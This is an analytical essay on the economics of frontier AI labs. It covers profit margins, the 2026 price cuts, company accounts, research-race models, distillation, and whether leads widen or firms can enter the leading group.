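Anthropic's actual figures are similar in size. In the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by about $13.9 billion, or $2.3 billion a month. Its research computing cost $9.7 billion over the same period, a little over four months of those earnings. This suggests that a lead of a month or two would not be enough to break even at present rates of spending. Four months is not the break-even lead for any one model, however, because the research bill covers several models and experiments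 and leaves out salaries.

### Amodei's case and Patel's objection

In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a forecast of three or four profitable AI companies, which rests on Cournot's theory. His argument starts with a simplified lab that buys $100 billion of computing a year, half for research and half to serve customers. Each dollar spent on serving brings in three dollars of revenue, so the lab takes in $150 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion.

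Profit in this example depends mostly on forecasting, because the lab has to order its computing before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is half what it expected, the lab takes in $75 billion in revenue and loses $25 billion, although it has more chips left for research. If demand is higher than expected, profits rise but fewer chips are left for research. Amodei therefore doesn't expect the usual pattern, in which a company loses money until it reaches a certain size and is profitable from then on.

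Patel asked why a lab would spend only half its money on research. If AI progress is so valuable, he argued, every lab should spend a larger share, and competition would use up the profit. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. Raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion makes the next model only about 1.4 times as large, and the lab might gain more from spending that $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

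High costs of entry then keep the number of firms small. An investor with $100 billion would have to risk it on catching up with companies that have years of experience, and succeeding would lower the profits that attracted the investment.

Patel's deeper objection was that a lab's margin "is limited by how good the alternative is". He said a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margin. Amodei's picture therefore depends on progress never ending, because otherwise the alternatives would catch up. Amodei disagreed, arguing that margins would survive when spending on training levels off. He said it has to level off because computing can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly.

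Entry costs are a weak answer to Patel, because followers can match an old model for much less than $100 billion. If the leaders' models stopped improving, the extra value in the pricing formula would shrink towards zero within months, however expensive it was to join the frontier. Amodei's stronger reply is that a follower's model can reach the same score and still differ from the leader's. Different models appear to suit different kinds of programming, for example, and he expects models to differ more than cloud companies do.

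Amodei also raised an objection to his own view. If AI models can build other AI models, anyone might be able to make one. Patel added that few technologies spread as fast as AI research methods already do. Amodei thinks the same would then happen to every other industry, and he didn't claim to know what profits would look like.

### Selling tokens as a commodity business

Narayanan and Kapur argued in July 2026 that selling access to models comes unusually close to the conditions of Bertrand's paradox. At least three labs make similar models, and hundreds of public benchmarks make the similarity easy to see. The labs have similar costs and can all sell to the whole world, unlike a railway with a local monopoly. They can change prices at any time, competition from cheaper models makes collusion unlikely, and customers can switch easily.

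Narayanan and Kapur expect this pressure to become fully visible once research spending slows. They compare AI with railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines. In most of these industries, the companies that built expensive infrastructure ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, while the businesses that used it prospered. In the late 1990s, fibre-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed and investors lost about $2 trillion. The comparison is open to dispute. They cite their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, who thinks regulation, rather than competition, kept the railway, electricity and telecom companies from earning more.

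Nor could the industry easily make up for thin margins with volume. Narayanan and Kapur take an estimate that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a net margin of 5% would need annual revenue of:

$4 trillion / 5 / 0.05 = $16 trillion

$8 trillion / 5 / 0.05 = $32 trillion

The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's present economic output.

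Narayanan and Kapur suggest that labs could keep their profits by selling products that are hard to replace. A company's AI system can accumulate documents, memories of past work, custom instructions and connections to other software. Employees learn to use one product well and may forget how to do the work without it. When quality is hard to judge, as in legal or strategic advice, customers tend to stay with a supplier they trust. Narayanan and Kapur think the strongest lock-in could come from "digital workers", agents that work with every team in a company and learn things nobody has written down.

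A supplier can charge more when switching to a rival is expensive. Suppose a company pays a lab $100,000 a month, a rival offers an equally good service for $70,000, and moving would cost $600,000 in engineering time and disruption. The savings would take 20 months to cover the cost of moving. With new models coming out every few months, the company can hardly count on the rival staying cheaper for that long, so it stays with its current lab. If software that connects to every lab's models cuts the cost of moving to $60,000, the savings cover it in two months.

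### Where the arguments meet

Amodei attributes the cloud companies' profits to the cost and difficulty of entering the market, while Narayanan and Kapur attribute them to lock-in: fees for moving data out, services that work only on one cloud, and contracts with minimum spending. Airlines are also expensive to start but usually earn thin margins, so high entry costs can keep the number of firms low without making them profitable. This makes the cloud a better precedent for labs whose products are hard for customers to leave than for labs that sell tokens.

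A weak point in Narayanan and Kapur's theory is the claim that models are nearly interchangeable. Fradkin's data suggest that some customers prefer one model to another even at the same price. Bertrand's result holds only if all customers would switch for a slightly lower price and sellers have enough capacity to serve them. Narayanan and Kapur accept that computing is scarce now but expect the scarcity to end, while SemiAnalysis expects it to keep margins high.

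Lock-in is also the best available answer to Patel. A lab whose product is hard to leave could keep some margin even if models stopped improving and followers caught up. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months and argues that switching costs last longer, because companies have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software. But if a lab's model fell far enough behind, the value customers gave up by staying would exceed the cost of switching.

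The labs also face established rivals here. Microsoft and Google can make their AI appear free by bundling it with office software. Other companies, such as Salesforce and SAP, hold much of the data that would tie a customer to a lab. Large buyers also know about lock-in and can insist on being able to leave.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and September. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for new input, output and cached input, in that order. Where a new model replaced an old one, the earlier price is the old model's.

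| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
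| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

The leaders cut prices most on the models that followers were closest to matching. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its small model, by about 90% in three months. OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost indicates that without the July cut, Luna would have been a worse buy than DeepSeek V4 Pro. By late September, Luna's input price was below the $0.14 that DeepSeek had charged for its small V4 Flash model in April, though Luna's output still cost more. At the top of the range, by contrast, Anthropic kept Fable's input and output prices at $10 and $50, and OpenAI chose the same prices for GPT-6 Astra. Quality-based pricing predicts this pattern, since the best models had the most extra value to charge for.

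Competition between the leaders mattered too. The two labs released cheaper models on the same day, and Woolf describes their cuts as tit-for-tat. He finds the new models hard to tell apart in use, and a programmer can try another by changing a setting. In his experience, GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Astra at a fifth of the input price. If many customers agree with him, OpenAI has undercut its own best model along with Anthropic's, and prices for the top models may fall.

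Anthropic's cut to cached input was larger than it looks in the table, but smaller than Woolf suggests. He puts the saving for coding agents at 70 to 75%, on the grounds that cached text makes up nearly all of their token spending. According to Forkast, Anthropic reports savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agents' work. The lower figures are easy to reproduce. Suppose an agent uses 96 million tokens of cached input, 3 million of new input and 1 million of output:

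Fable 5: $96 + $30 + $50 = $176

Fable 5.1: $24 + $30 + $50 = $104

The saving is 41%. Cached input was 96% of the tokens but only 55% of the bill.

Falling prices don't prove that margins are shrinking, because running the models also became cheaper. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. Customers also bought more. On Vercel's service, the average cost per token fell by 57% between April and October while total spending rose, according to data cited by Woolf. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) links OpenAI's recovery to both aggressive price cuts and new models.

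### What the accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, gives the best evidence on margins. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.28 billion and the cost of serving tokens was $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, and SemiAnalysis had estimated in July that the margin on the API was at least 85%. The growth rates Kahn reports imply a margin of only about 12% a year earlier. Followers were months behind throughout that year, so a leader's gross margin can be high and rising even when its lead is short.

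Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. This measure subtracts research and other running costs but leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those items included, Anthropic lost $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Excluding only the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

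Price competition seems to have caused little of the decline. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or 3.5% of its revenue, and mainly blames expensive short-term computing. In Amodei's simplified model of a lab, unexpectedly high demand raises profit because the lab moves chips from research to serving customers. Anthropic evidently preferred to buy more chips at a high price.

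However, the third quarter ended too soon to show the full effect of the price cuts. Fable 5.1 was on sale for only the last month of the quarter and Opus 5.5 for only the last nine days. The fourth-quarter results will be a much better test.

OpenAI is in a far worse position. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). These figures imply that costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The loss still fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. Payment in shares cost another $2.6 billion.

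Pejic calculates that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. That ratio makes one quarter look more informative than it is, because Anthropic's result was close to zero and depended on the donation charges. The adjusted results, which are a better comparison, show a profit of roughly $2.5 billion for Anthropic and a loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable either. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's but doesn't explain a difference of over $13 billion in profit.

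Two labs with equally good models can thus have very different finances. A likely reason is that OpenAI serves many consumers who pay nothing. Competition from followers can't be the main reason, since both labs face the same followers. OpenAI is trying to earn more from its free users through advertising. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the expected advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's annualised revenue.

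Anthropic's own plans lend some support to Patel's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve its own AI. A company that expected to rely on its existing products would be unlikely to write this. Still, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so continual research doesn't have to consume all the profit.

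### How locked in the customers are

The labs seem to price subscriptions low to win loyal customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the usage allowed by a $200 monthly plan would cost $8,000 through the API at Anthropic and $12,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic would lose money on its plan if the average subscriber used more than 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI would lose money above 5.7%. Selling below cost makes sense if customers become attached to the product and pay more later. Anthropic has already moved its large business customers to paying by the token.

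Some of those customers object to the cost. An investor, an AI consultant and a company founder described problems with the cost of AI to Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The consultant said one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A few large buyers also have considerable bargaining power. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from two customers, according to Patience, and losing either could cost it more than three months of price cuts.

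Most of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, a method of lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur describe. So far these agreements cover a small part of its business. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its second-quarter revenue. Customers who stay longer than their contracts require will do so because they prefer Claude or find switching troublesome, and a follower's next model could change that preference.

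## Do leads widen or close over time?

The best open-weight models have stayed months behind the best closed ones since 2023, although the leading labs have far more money and computing power. Economists who study research races have found that a lead can grow in some industries and vanish in others, depending on which firm gains more from the next advance and how easily rivals can copy it. In AI, the leaders' advantages and the followers' copying have so far roughly offset each other.

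### Differences in speed

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month and is 8 points ahead, which is a lag of four months. A follower that improves 10% faster gains 2.2 points a month, so it closes the gap by 0.2 points a month and takes 8 / 0.2 = 40 months to catch up. To catch up within a year, it would have to improve a third faster than the leader.

If instead the leader speeds up by 25% while the follower continues at 2 points a month, the position after a year is:

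Gap: 8 + 12 × (2.5 − 2) = 14 points

Lag: 14 / 2.5 = 5.6 months

The gap has grown by 75% and the lag by 40%. If the difference in speed lasted, both would keep growing.

### Which firm has more to gain

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the leader in a two-firm race works harder than the follower. In their model, each firm chooses how much effort to put into research, and the gap between the firms changes depending on effort and luck. They found that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' combined profits from sales minus the cost of their efforts.

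Suppose a leader earns $5 billion a year and its follower earns nothing. If the follower caught up, price competition would leave each firm with $1 billion a year, so the leader would lose $4 billion while the follower would gain only $1 billion. The leader therefore has more reason to work hard, and its lead tends to grow.

Now suppose customers value variety, so that the follower earns $3 billion and each firm earns $4.5 billion when they are level. Being caught would cost the leader $0.5 billion, and catching up would bring the follower $1.5 billion. The follower has more to gain than the leader has to lose, so the gap tends to close. The AI market has some features of both examples. Labs with similar models cut their prices in 2026, but some customers prefer one model to another even when the two score the same.

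The cost of research also affects whether leads widen or close. In *A Theory of Rivalry*, an unpublished paper by Rasmusen (1989), two firms compete over a fixed prize and both try hardest when they are level. A follower that catches up therefore has to spend more from then on, while a leader that stays ahead avoids that expense. This gives the leader the stronger incentive in every period except the last. But the result isn't general, because Budd and colleagues found cases in which the follower works harder even when all the other effects favour the leader.

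A follower can also fall further behind because of the kind of research it chooses. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, assumes that both firms have the same fixed budget and choose between two research methods. Firms that use the same method succeed or fail together. Suppose one method works 50% of the time and the other 45%. If both firms use the better method, the gap never changes. If the follower uses the other one, the chances are:

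Gap closes by a step: 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%

Gap widens by a step: 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%

The follower may accept these odds because copying the leader's choice would keep it behind, but on average its gamble widens the gap. Cabral warns that the result may not hold with more than two firms, and AI has at least three leaders and many followers.

Most followers in AI seem to have followed the leaders' path. According to Cloutier and colleagues, they identify a leader's main advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. This can keep a follower close, but Lambert thinks open models would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as a way to train models at a hundredth of the current cost.

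### What copying does to the race

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) added copying to this kind of race. Each industry in the model has two firms, and the follower must draw level before it can take the lead. A firm's effort, x, is the average number of advances it would make in a year, and effort costs βx²/2. Copying gives the follower an extra chance h of catching up, whatever its effort.

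In the simplest version, a firm can be at most one step ahead and does no research while it leads. The effort of a level firm, x₀, and of a follower, x₁, then satisfy:

x₀²/2 + (r + h)x₀ = G₀/β

x₁²/2 + (r + h + x₀)x₁ = G₁/β + x₀²/2

Here r is the interest rate, G₀ is the extra profit from moving ahead and G₁ is the extra profit from drawing level. The table uses r = 5%, β = 8 and the profits from the first example above, which make G₀ $4 billion and G₁ $1 billion. The last column is the number of times a year that either firm moves the frontier forward.

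| Ease of copying (h) | Average time to copy | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Time spent level | Frontier advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.95 | 0.47 | 20% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.59 | 0.24 | 38% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.23 | 0.07 | 82% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 0.05 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.10 |

A little copying speeds up progress because it makes the firms level more often, and firms have the strongest reason to innovate when they are level. When copying is very easy, a lead disappears before the leader can earn much from it, so both firms nearly stop innovating. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their more general calculations.

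Leading AI labs plainly keep doing research, so the simplest version of the model, in which leaders stop, is an exaggeration. In the general model, leaders do research, but less than level firms do. When Aghion and colleagues assumed that catching up is harder from further behind, leaders and level firms did more research, followers did less, and firms were level less often. AI labs can also overtake each other with a single release, which the model rules out. The main results would still hold if a follower could jump slightly ahead, but a large jump would make it a different kind of race.

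Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a related result for AI labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. The labs' actual spending suggests they expect their leads to last long enough to be worth having.

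### Money, data and secrecy

A leader with more revenue can buy more computing power, train a better model and earn still more. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, and the length of training. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Few followers could increase their budgets that fast.

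However, Amodei described performance as log-linear in training, which means that each multiplication of the effort adds about the same number of points. Suppose ten times the computing adds 20 points. The gap between two equally skilled labs is then:

gap = 20 × log₁₀(leader's computing / follower's computing)

A leader is 6 points ahead with twice the follower's computing, 12 points ahead with four times as much, and 20 points ahead with ten times as much. If both labs triple their computing every year, the gap stays the same. It widens only if the leader increases its computing by a larger factor than the follower does. Lambert suggests that this relationship may be why the American labs have only small margins despite their much larger resources.

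Customers' use of a model can help its developer improve it. If an agent repeatedly fails to update a company's accounts, for example, the developer can build training tasks to correct the weakness. A follower with few customers sees fewer such failures. But Lambert counts user data among the advantages that have brought only small gains. He expects open-weight models to stay closest in coding, where anyone can collect public code and a computer can check the results.

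A lab can also protect its lead by not releasing its best model, since competitors then can't study the model's answers or train on them. Aghion and colleagues call this strategy shelving and found that a leader may choose it, but never when its latest innovation puts it only one step ahead. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too close together to hold back a better model for long without losing customers. Some delays have other causes. *7/9*, a newsletter post from July 2026, reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because the American government asked it to.

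### AI that does AI research

AI could widen leads by speeding up research at the firms that develop it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October 2026, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

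How much a 46% success rate speeds up research depends on how much of the work agents can take over. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent on the staff's work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If agents did 46% of the staff's work instantly, the project would take 77 days, so the lab would work about 30% faster rather than 46%. Even if they did all of it, the project would still take 50 days unless the lab also had more computing for its experiments. The true speedup from OpenAI's agents is probably below 30%, because the 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give them.

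Followers can use AI in their research too. Suppose the leader's unreleased models speed up its research by 30%, and the models available to a follower speed up its research by 20%. If both labs previously gained 2 points a month, they now gain 2.6 and 2.4. An 8-point gap grows to 10.4 points after a year, but the lag is 10.4 / 2.6 = 4 months, the same as before. The leader's research has to speed up by much more than the follower's for the lag to grow.

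The cost of running agents may give leaders a larger advantage than early access does. In the November figures, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices, and some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000. A follower with 300 researchers would pay $180 million a year for the same use, while OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models. The median has risen fast, from just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Mink in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*. He thinks early access and large budgets may give frontier labs an advantage, but says its size is still hard to measure.

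### Ideas, people and cheaper training

A lab can keep its model's parameters secret more easily than the ideas behind them. Narayanan and Kapur point out that the main methods of improving models, such as using more computing power and training them by trial and error, spread so fast that the leading labs adopted them at almost the same time. A successful product can show competitors that a method works, even if its developer publishes no details.

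For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, when several labs were already publishing research on giving models more time to think. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 was 12 points behind on the tests used by Cloutier and colleagues, whereas open models had been 36 points behind closed ones at the start of the previous period. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

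Employees also take knowledge with them when they move between labs. The researcher Max Schwarzer, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic, according to gentic.news. Lambert also describes researchers in Silicon Valley discussing their employers' technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese developers share more openly by publishing their models and building on one another's work. This helps them avoid repeating experiments, so one lab's discovery can soon improve several followers' models.

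Open weights mainly close the gaps among followers. If Alibaba publishes a good model, a smaller company can start from it and spend its budget on further training. Until that training succeeds, the company is no closer to Anthropic's best model than Alibaba was. A leader that published its own weights would erase its lead at once, so leaders have good reason to keep their best models closed.

Cheaper training has a similar limit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Improvements like this let a follower match older models for less money, but a leader can use them to build a better model on its existing budget. Falling costs therefore help followers stay close without necessarily helping them catch up.

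Cloutier and colleagues find that leads open and close in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead by discovering a new way to improve models, and the others then learn to do the same. The team also reports that open-weight models have taken about half as long to catch up in each new period. The time fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning period to 4.8 months in the present one.

Three periods are too few to establish a trend. The leaders also began releasing models more often, with the average time between releases falling from 120 days to 51. Followers now catch up to a leading model in 4.8 months instead of 8.5, but the leaders release almost three models in that time, up from about two.

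### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of tasks and collects its answers. It discards those that fail a check, such as programs that don't run, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. For each token, training reduces the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's token)

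The loss is 2.3 if the student model gives the teacher model's token a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if it gives it 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to solve similar tasks the way the teacher did. The student can learn more from each answer if its developer can also see the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens, but customers of closed models mostly see only the text.

Distillation saves the most effort on tasks the student model can hardly ever solve. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, so a student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it learns from. A teacher model that solves the same problem half the time provides a correct solution in about two attempts.

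Lambert thinks distillation from the best closed models explains much of how open-weight developers keep up, but that it is becoming less important because models now learn more from their own attempts and less from copying a teacher model. Distillation can't remove the lag, because a follower can't start until it has access to the teacher. If the follower then takes a month to collect answers, two to train the student and one to test it, the student comes out four months after its teacher.

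In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's researchers had responded to a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in 2025, during Nature's review of their paper on R1. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train it would have included some text written by AI.

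Anthropic's figures measure how much the developers allegedly took, but not how much it improved their models. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, less than 0.2% of the 18 trillion tokens in Qwen2.5-72B's initial training. That is too little to replace a developer's own training, but it could still teach a model a lot about particular skills, because a correct solution to a hard programming task is far more useful than an average web page.

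### Why a lag can stay the same

A follower gains more from copying the leader when it is further behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about agreements to slow AI development, divides a follower's progress into its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. A simple calculation based on this idea shows how a lag can last for years without growing or shrinking.

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month. The follower gains 1.2 points from its own research, and copying closes another 10% of the gap each month. The gap stops changing when both labs advance at the same speed:

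1.2 + 0.1 × gap = 2

gap = 8 points, or a lag of 4 months

Copying narrows the gap when it is larger than 8 points, and the leader widens it when it is smaller. The table shows where the gap and lag settle after various changes.

| Change | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| Leader gains 25% more a month | 13 | 5.2 |
| Both labs' own research is 25% faster | 10 | 4 |
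| Copying closes 20% of the gap a month | 4 | 2 |
| Copying closes 5% of the gap a month | 16 | 8 |

When rivals can copy the leader, a leader that speeds up by 25% sees its gap settle at 13 points instead of growing forever, as it did without copying. Making copying harder can lengthen the lag more than faster research does, which gives a lab good reason to hide its models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts.

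Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. In the example calculation, a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for 5.1 months, longer than the four-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. A leader that slowed down alone would therefore risk losing its position.

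### The leaderboard study

Raman and colleagues offer both a theory of convergence and a test of it. Their developers divide investment among fields such as coding and mathematics. Each one tries to maximise its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by the importance of each field, minus the cost of its investment:

payoff = average weighted win rate − cost of total investment

If all developers are equally good at turning investment into ability, their models can all end up with the same strengths. Differences between developers can lead them to specialise. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive as the other in a different field, and each invests only in its stronger field. But in another example, two developers with very different research abilities invest in different things and still end up with models that have almost identical strengths.

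The theory also predicts that followers catch up completely under two conditions. The benefit of further investment must shrink towards zero, and followers must keep improving in proportion to their gaps. The leader then slows down while the followers continue to close in. The second condition is plausible because developers can often improve more easily in the fields where they are weak. The first is harder to apply to AI at present. In the model, no developer would spend more than a fixed amount per period, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. In practice, labs' budgets have grown so fast that the leaders have continued to advance even though each dollar buys less.

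Raman and colleagues used LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, focusing on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each release, they compared how far the developer had trailed the best rival in a category with how much its new model improved in that category.

Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A developer that trailed by 10 more points improved by 4.8 points more on average, after allowing for its usual progress in the category and the category's general progress that quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure, and it was strongest among weaker models. Chance can produce part of this pattern, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers found that measurement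 noise alone didn't explain it.

The leader improves as well, so this doesn't mean that every release closes 48% of the gap to the leader. Changes in the gaps are better evidence of convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th models shrank by 61% and 66%. One company could fill several places in the ranking, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

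On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer 64% of the time. If the 10th model had been 100 points behind, a 53% reduction would leave it 47 points behind. People would then prefer the leader's answer only 57% of the time, a difference many users would hardly notice.

Developers' distinct strengths were only partly stable. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either strong in every quarter or weak in every quarter, relative to its overall level. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. These differences grew at first and later shrank.

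Models have converged on the kind of use that LM Arena measures, but they may not have converged on the most profitable work. LM Arena users vote on answers they can read and compare. Once several models answer ordinary questions well, voters may be unable to tell that one of them is much better at a day-long programming task. Epoch AI's broader index doesn't show a similar narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

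### Could self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

A follower can fall further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind the leader. Some people expect a lab whose AI improves itself to pull away from everyone else, because each better model speeds up the research that produces the next. Suppose this process doubles every lab's speed each year, and a follower goes through the same stages four months after the leader. If the leader now gains 2 points a month on a capability measure, it is about 7 points ahead. The gap grows to 14 points after one year, 29 after two and 57 after three.

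Self-improvement can make a short lead far more valuable without making it longer. A gap of 57 points might separate a model that helps researchers from one that replaces them. But the lead would become permanent only if something stopped the follower from going through the same stages. For example, the leader could keep its best models to itself or use its profits to buy most of the available chips.

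Narayanan and Kapur consider such a runaway lead highly implausible and expect the frontier to stay competitive. *7/9* describes a few days in July 2026 when many commentators thought self-improvement had made Anthropic the sole leader. Within two days, Meta and SpaceXAI released models that were among the best available for their price. This is weak evidence against a lasting lead, because the post expresses doubt that either model matched the leaders in capability.

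Amodei worries that AI able to build AI might let anyone make a good model, which would narrow leads. A company that could run automated experts wouldn't need hundreds of rare human ones. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, followers could download an automated researcher about six months after the leader had one, even if the leader didn't share its own.

But a downloaded researcher still needs computing power to run and to carry out experiments. Self-improving AI would therefore probably spread expertise faster than the computing power needed to use it. A small company might learn how to build a frontier model and still be unable to afford the training. The leaders would lose much of their advantage from skilled staff and secret methods, while having more chips would matter more.

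This also suggests that in a runaway lead, the lag would lengthen over several generations of models, even for followers with plenty of chips. A growing capability gap alone wouldn't be enough to identify one. The estimates for 2026 don't show the lag lengthening in this way, and in November OpenAI was only level with Anthropic, despite having some of the most heavily automated research in the industry.

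## Can firms still enter or return to the leading group?

A company with enough money can still build a model close to the best. Meta did so in October 2026, a year and a half after its Llama 4 models failed. Selling such a model is harder. The leading firms' shares of business spending have changed greatly since 2023, but no newcomer has taken a large share.

### Why a bigger market may not have more firms

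If entering a market costs a fixed amount, growth brings in more sellers. In Cournot's theory, with a price elasticity of 1, each of n equal firms earns S/n² before paying its fixed cost F, where S is customers' total spending. Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost:

S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

With $100 billion of spending and a fixed cost of $4 billion, the market has room for five firms. If spending grows to $400 billion, the market has room for ten.

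The economist John Sutton pointed out that in some industries firms choose their fixed costs. In a larger market a better product earns more, so every firm spends more on research or advertising, and a newcomer has to match the higher spending. He called these costs "endogenous sunk costs" because firms choose them and can't get the money back if they fail. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many more sellers in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar. But in heavily advertised industries, a few firms remained dominant even in the largest countries.

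A simple version of the theory shows why. Suppose customers will pay twice as much for a model that is twice as good, and improving quality by 1% raises a firm's fixed cost by β%. Firms improve their models until further improvement stops paying, and new firms enter until no profit is left. The number of firms then satisfies:

(n − 1)²/n = β/2

The equation no longer includes the size of the market. The table applies the equation to four guesses about how much better customers judge a model to be when its developer spends ten times as much.

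| Increase in what customers will pay | β | Number of firms | Spending per firm in a $100 billion market | In a $400 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.3 | 7.0 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | 5.7 | 4.6 | $5 billion | $19 billion |
| Twofold | 3.3 | 3.4 | $9 billion | $35 billion |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.3 | $19 billion | $77 billion |

In the third row, three labs make a small profit and a fourth would make a loss, whether the market is worth $100 billion or $400 billion. A larger market leads to more expensive models instead of more companies. Nobody knows which row best describes the AI market, and the theory doesn't predict which firms survive, so the three firms in the market could keep changing.

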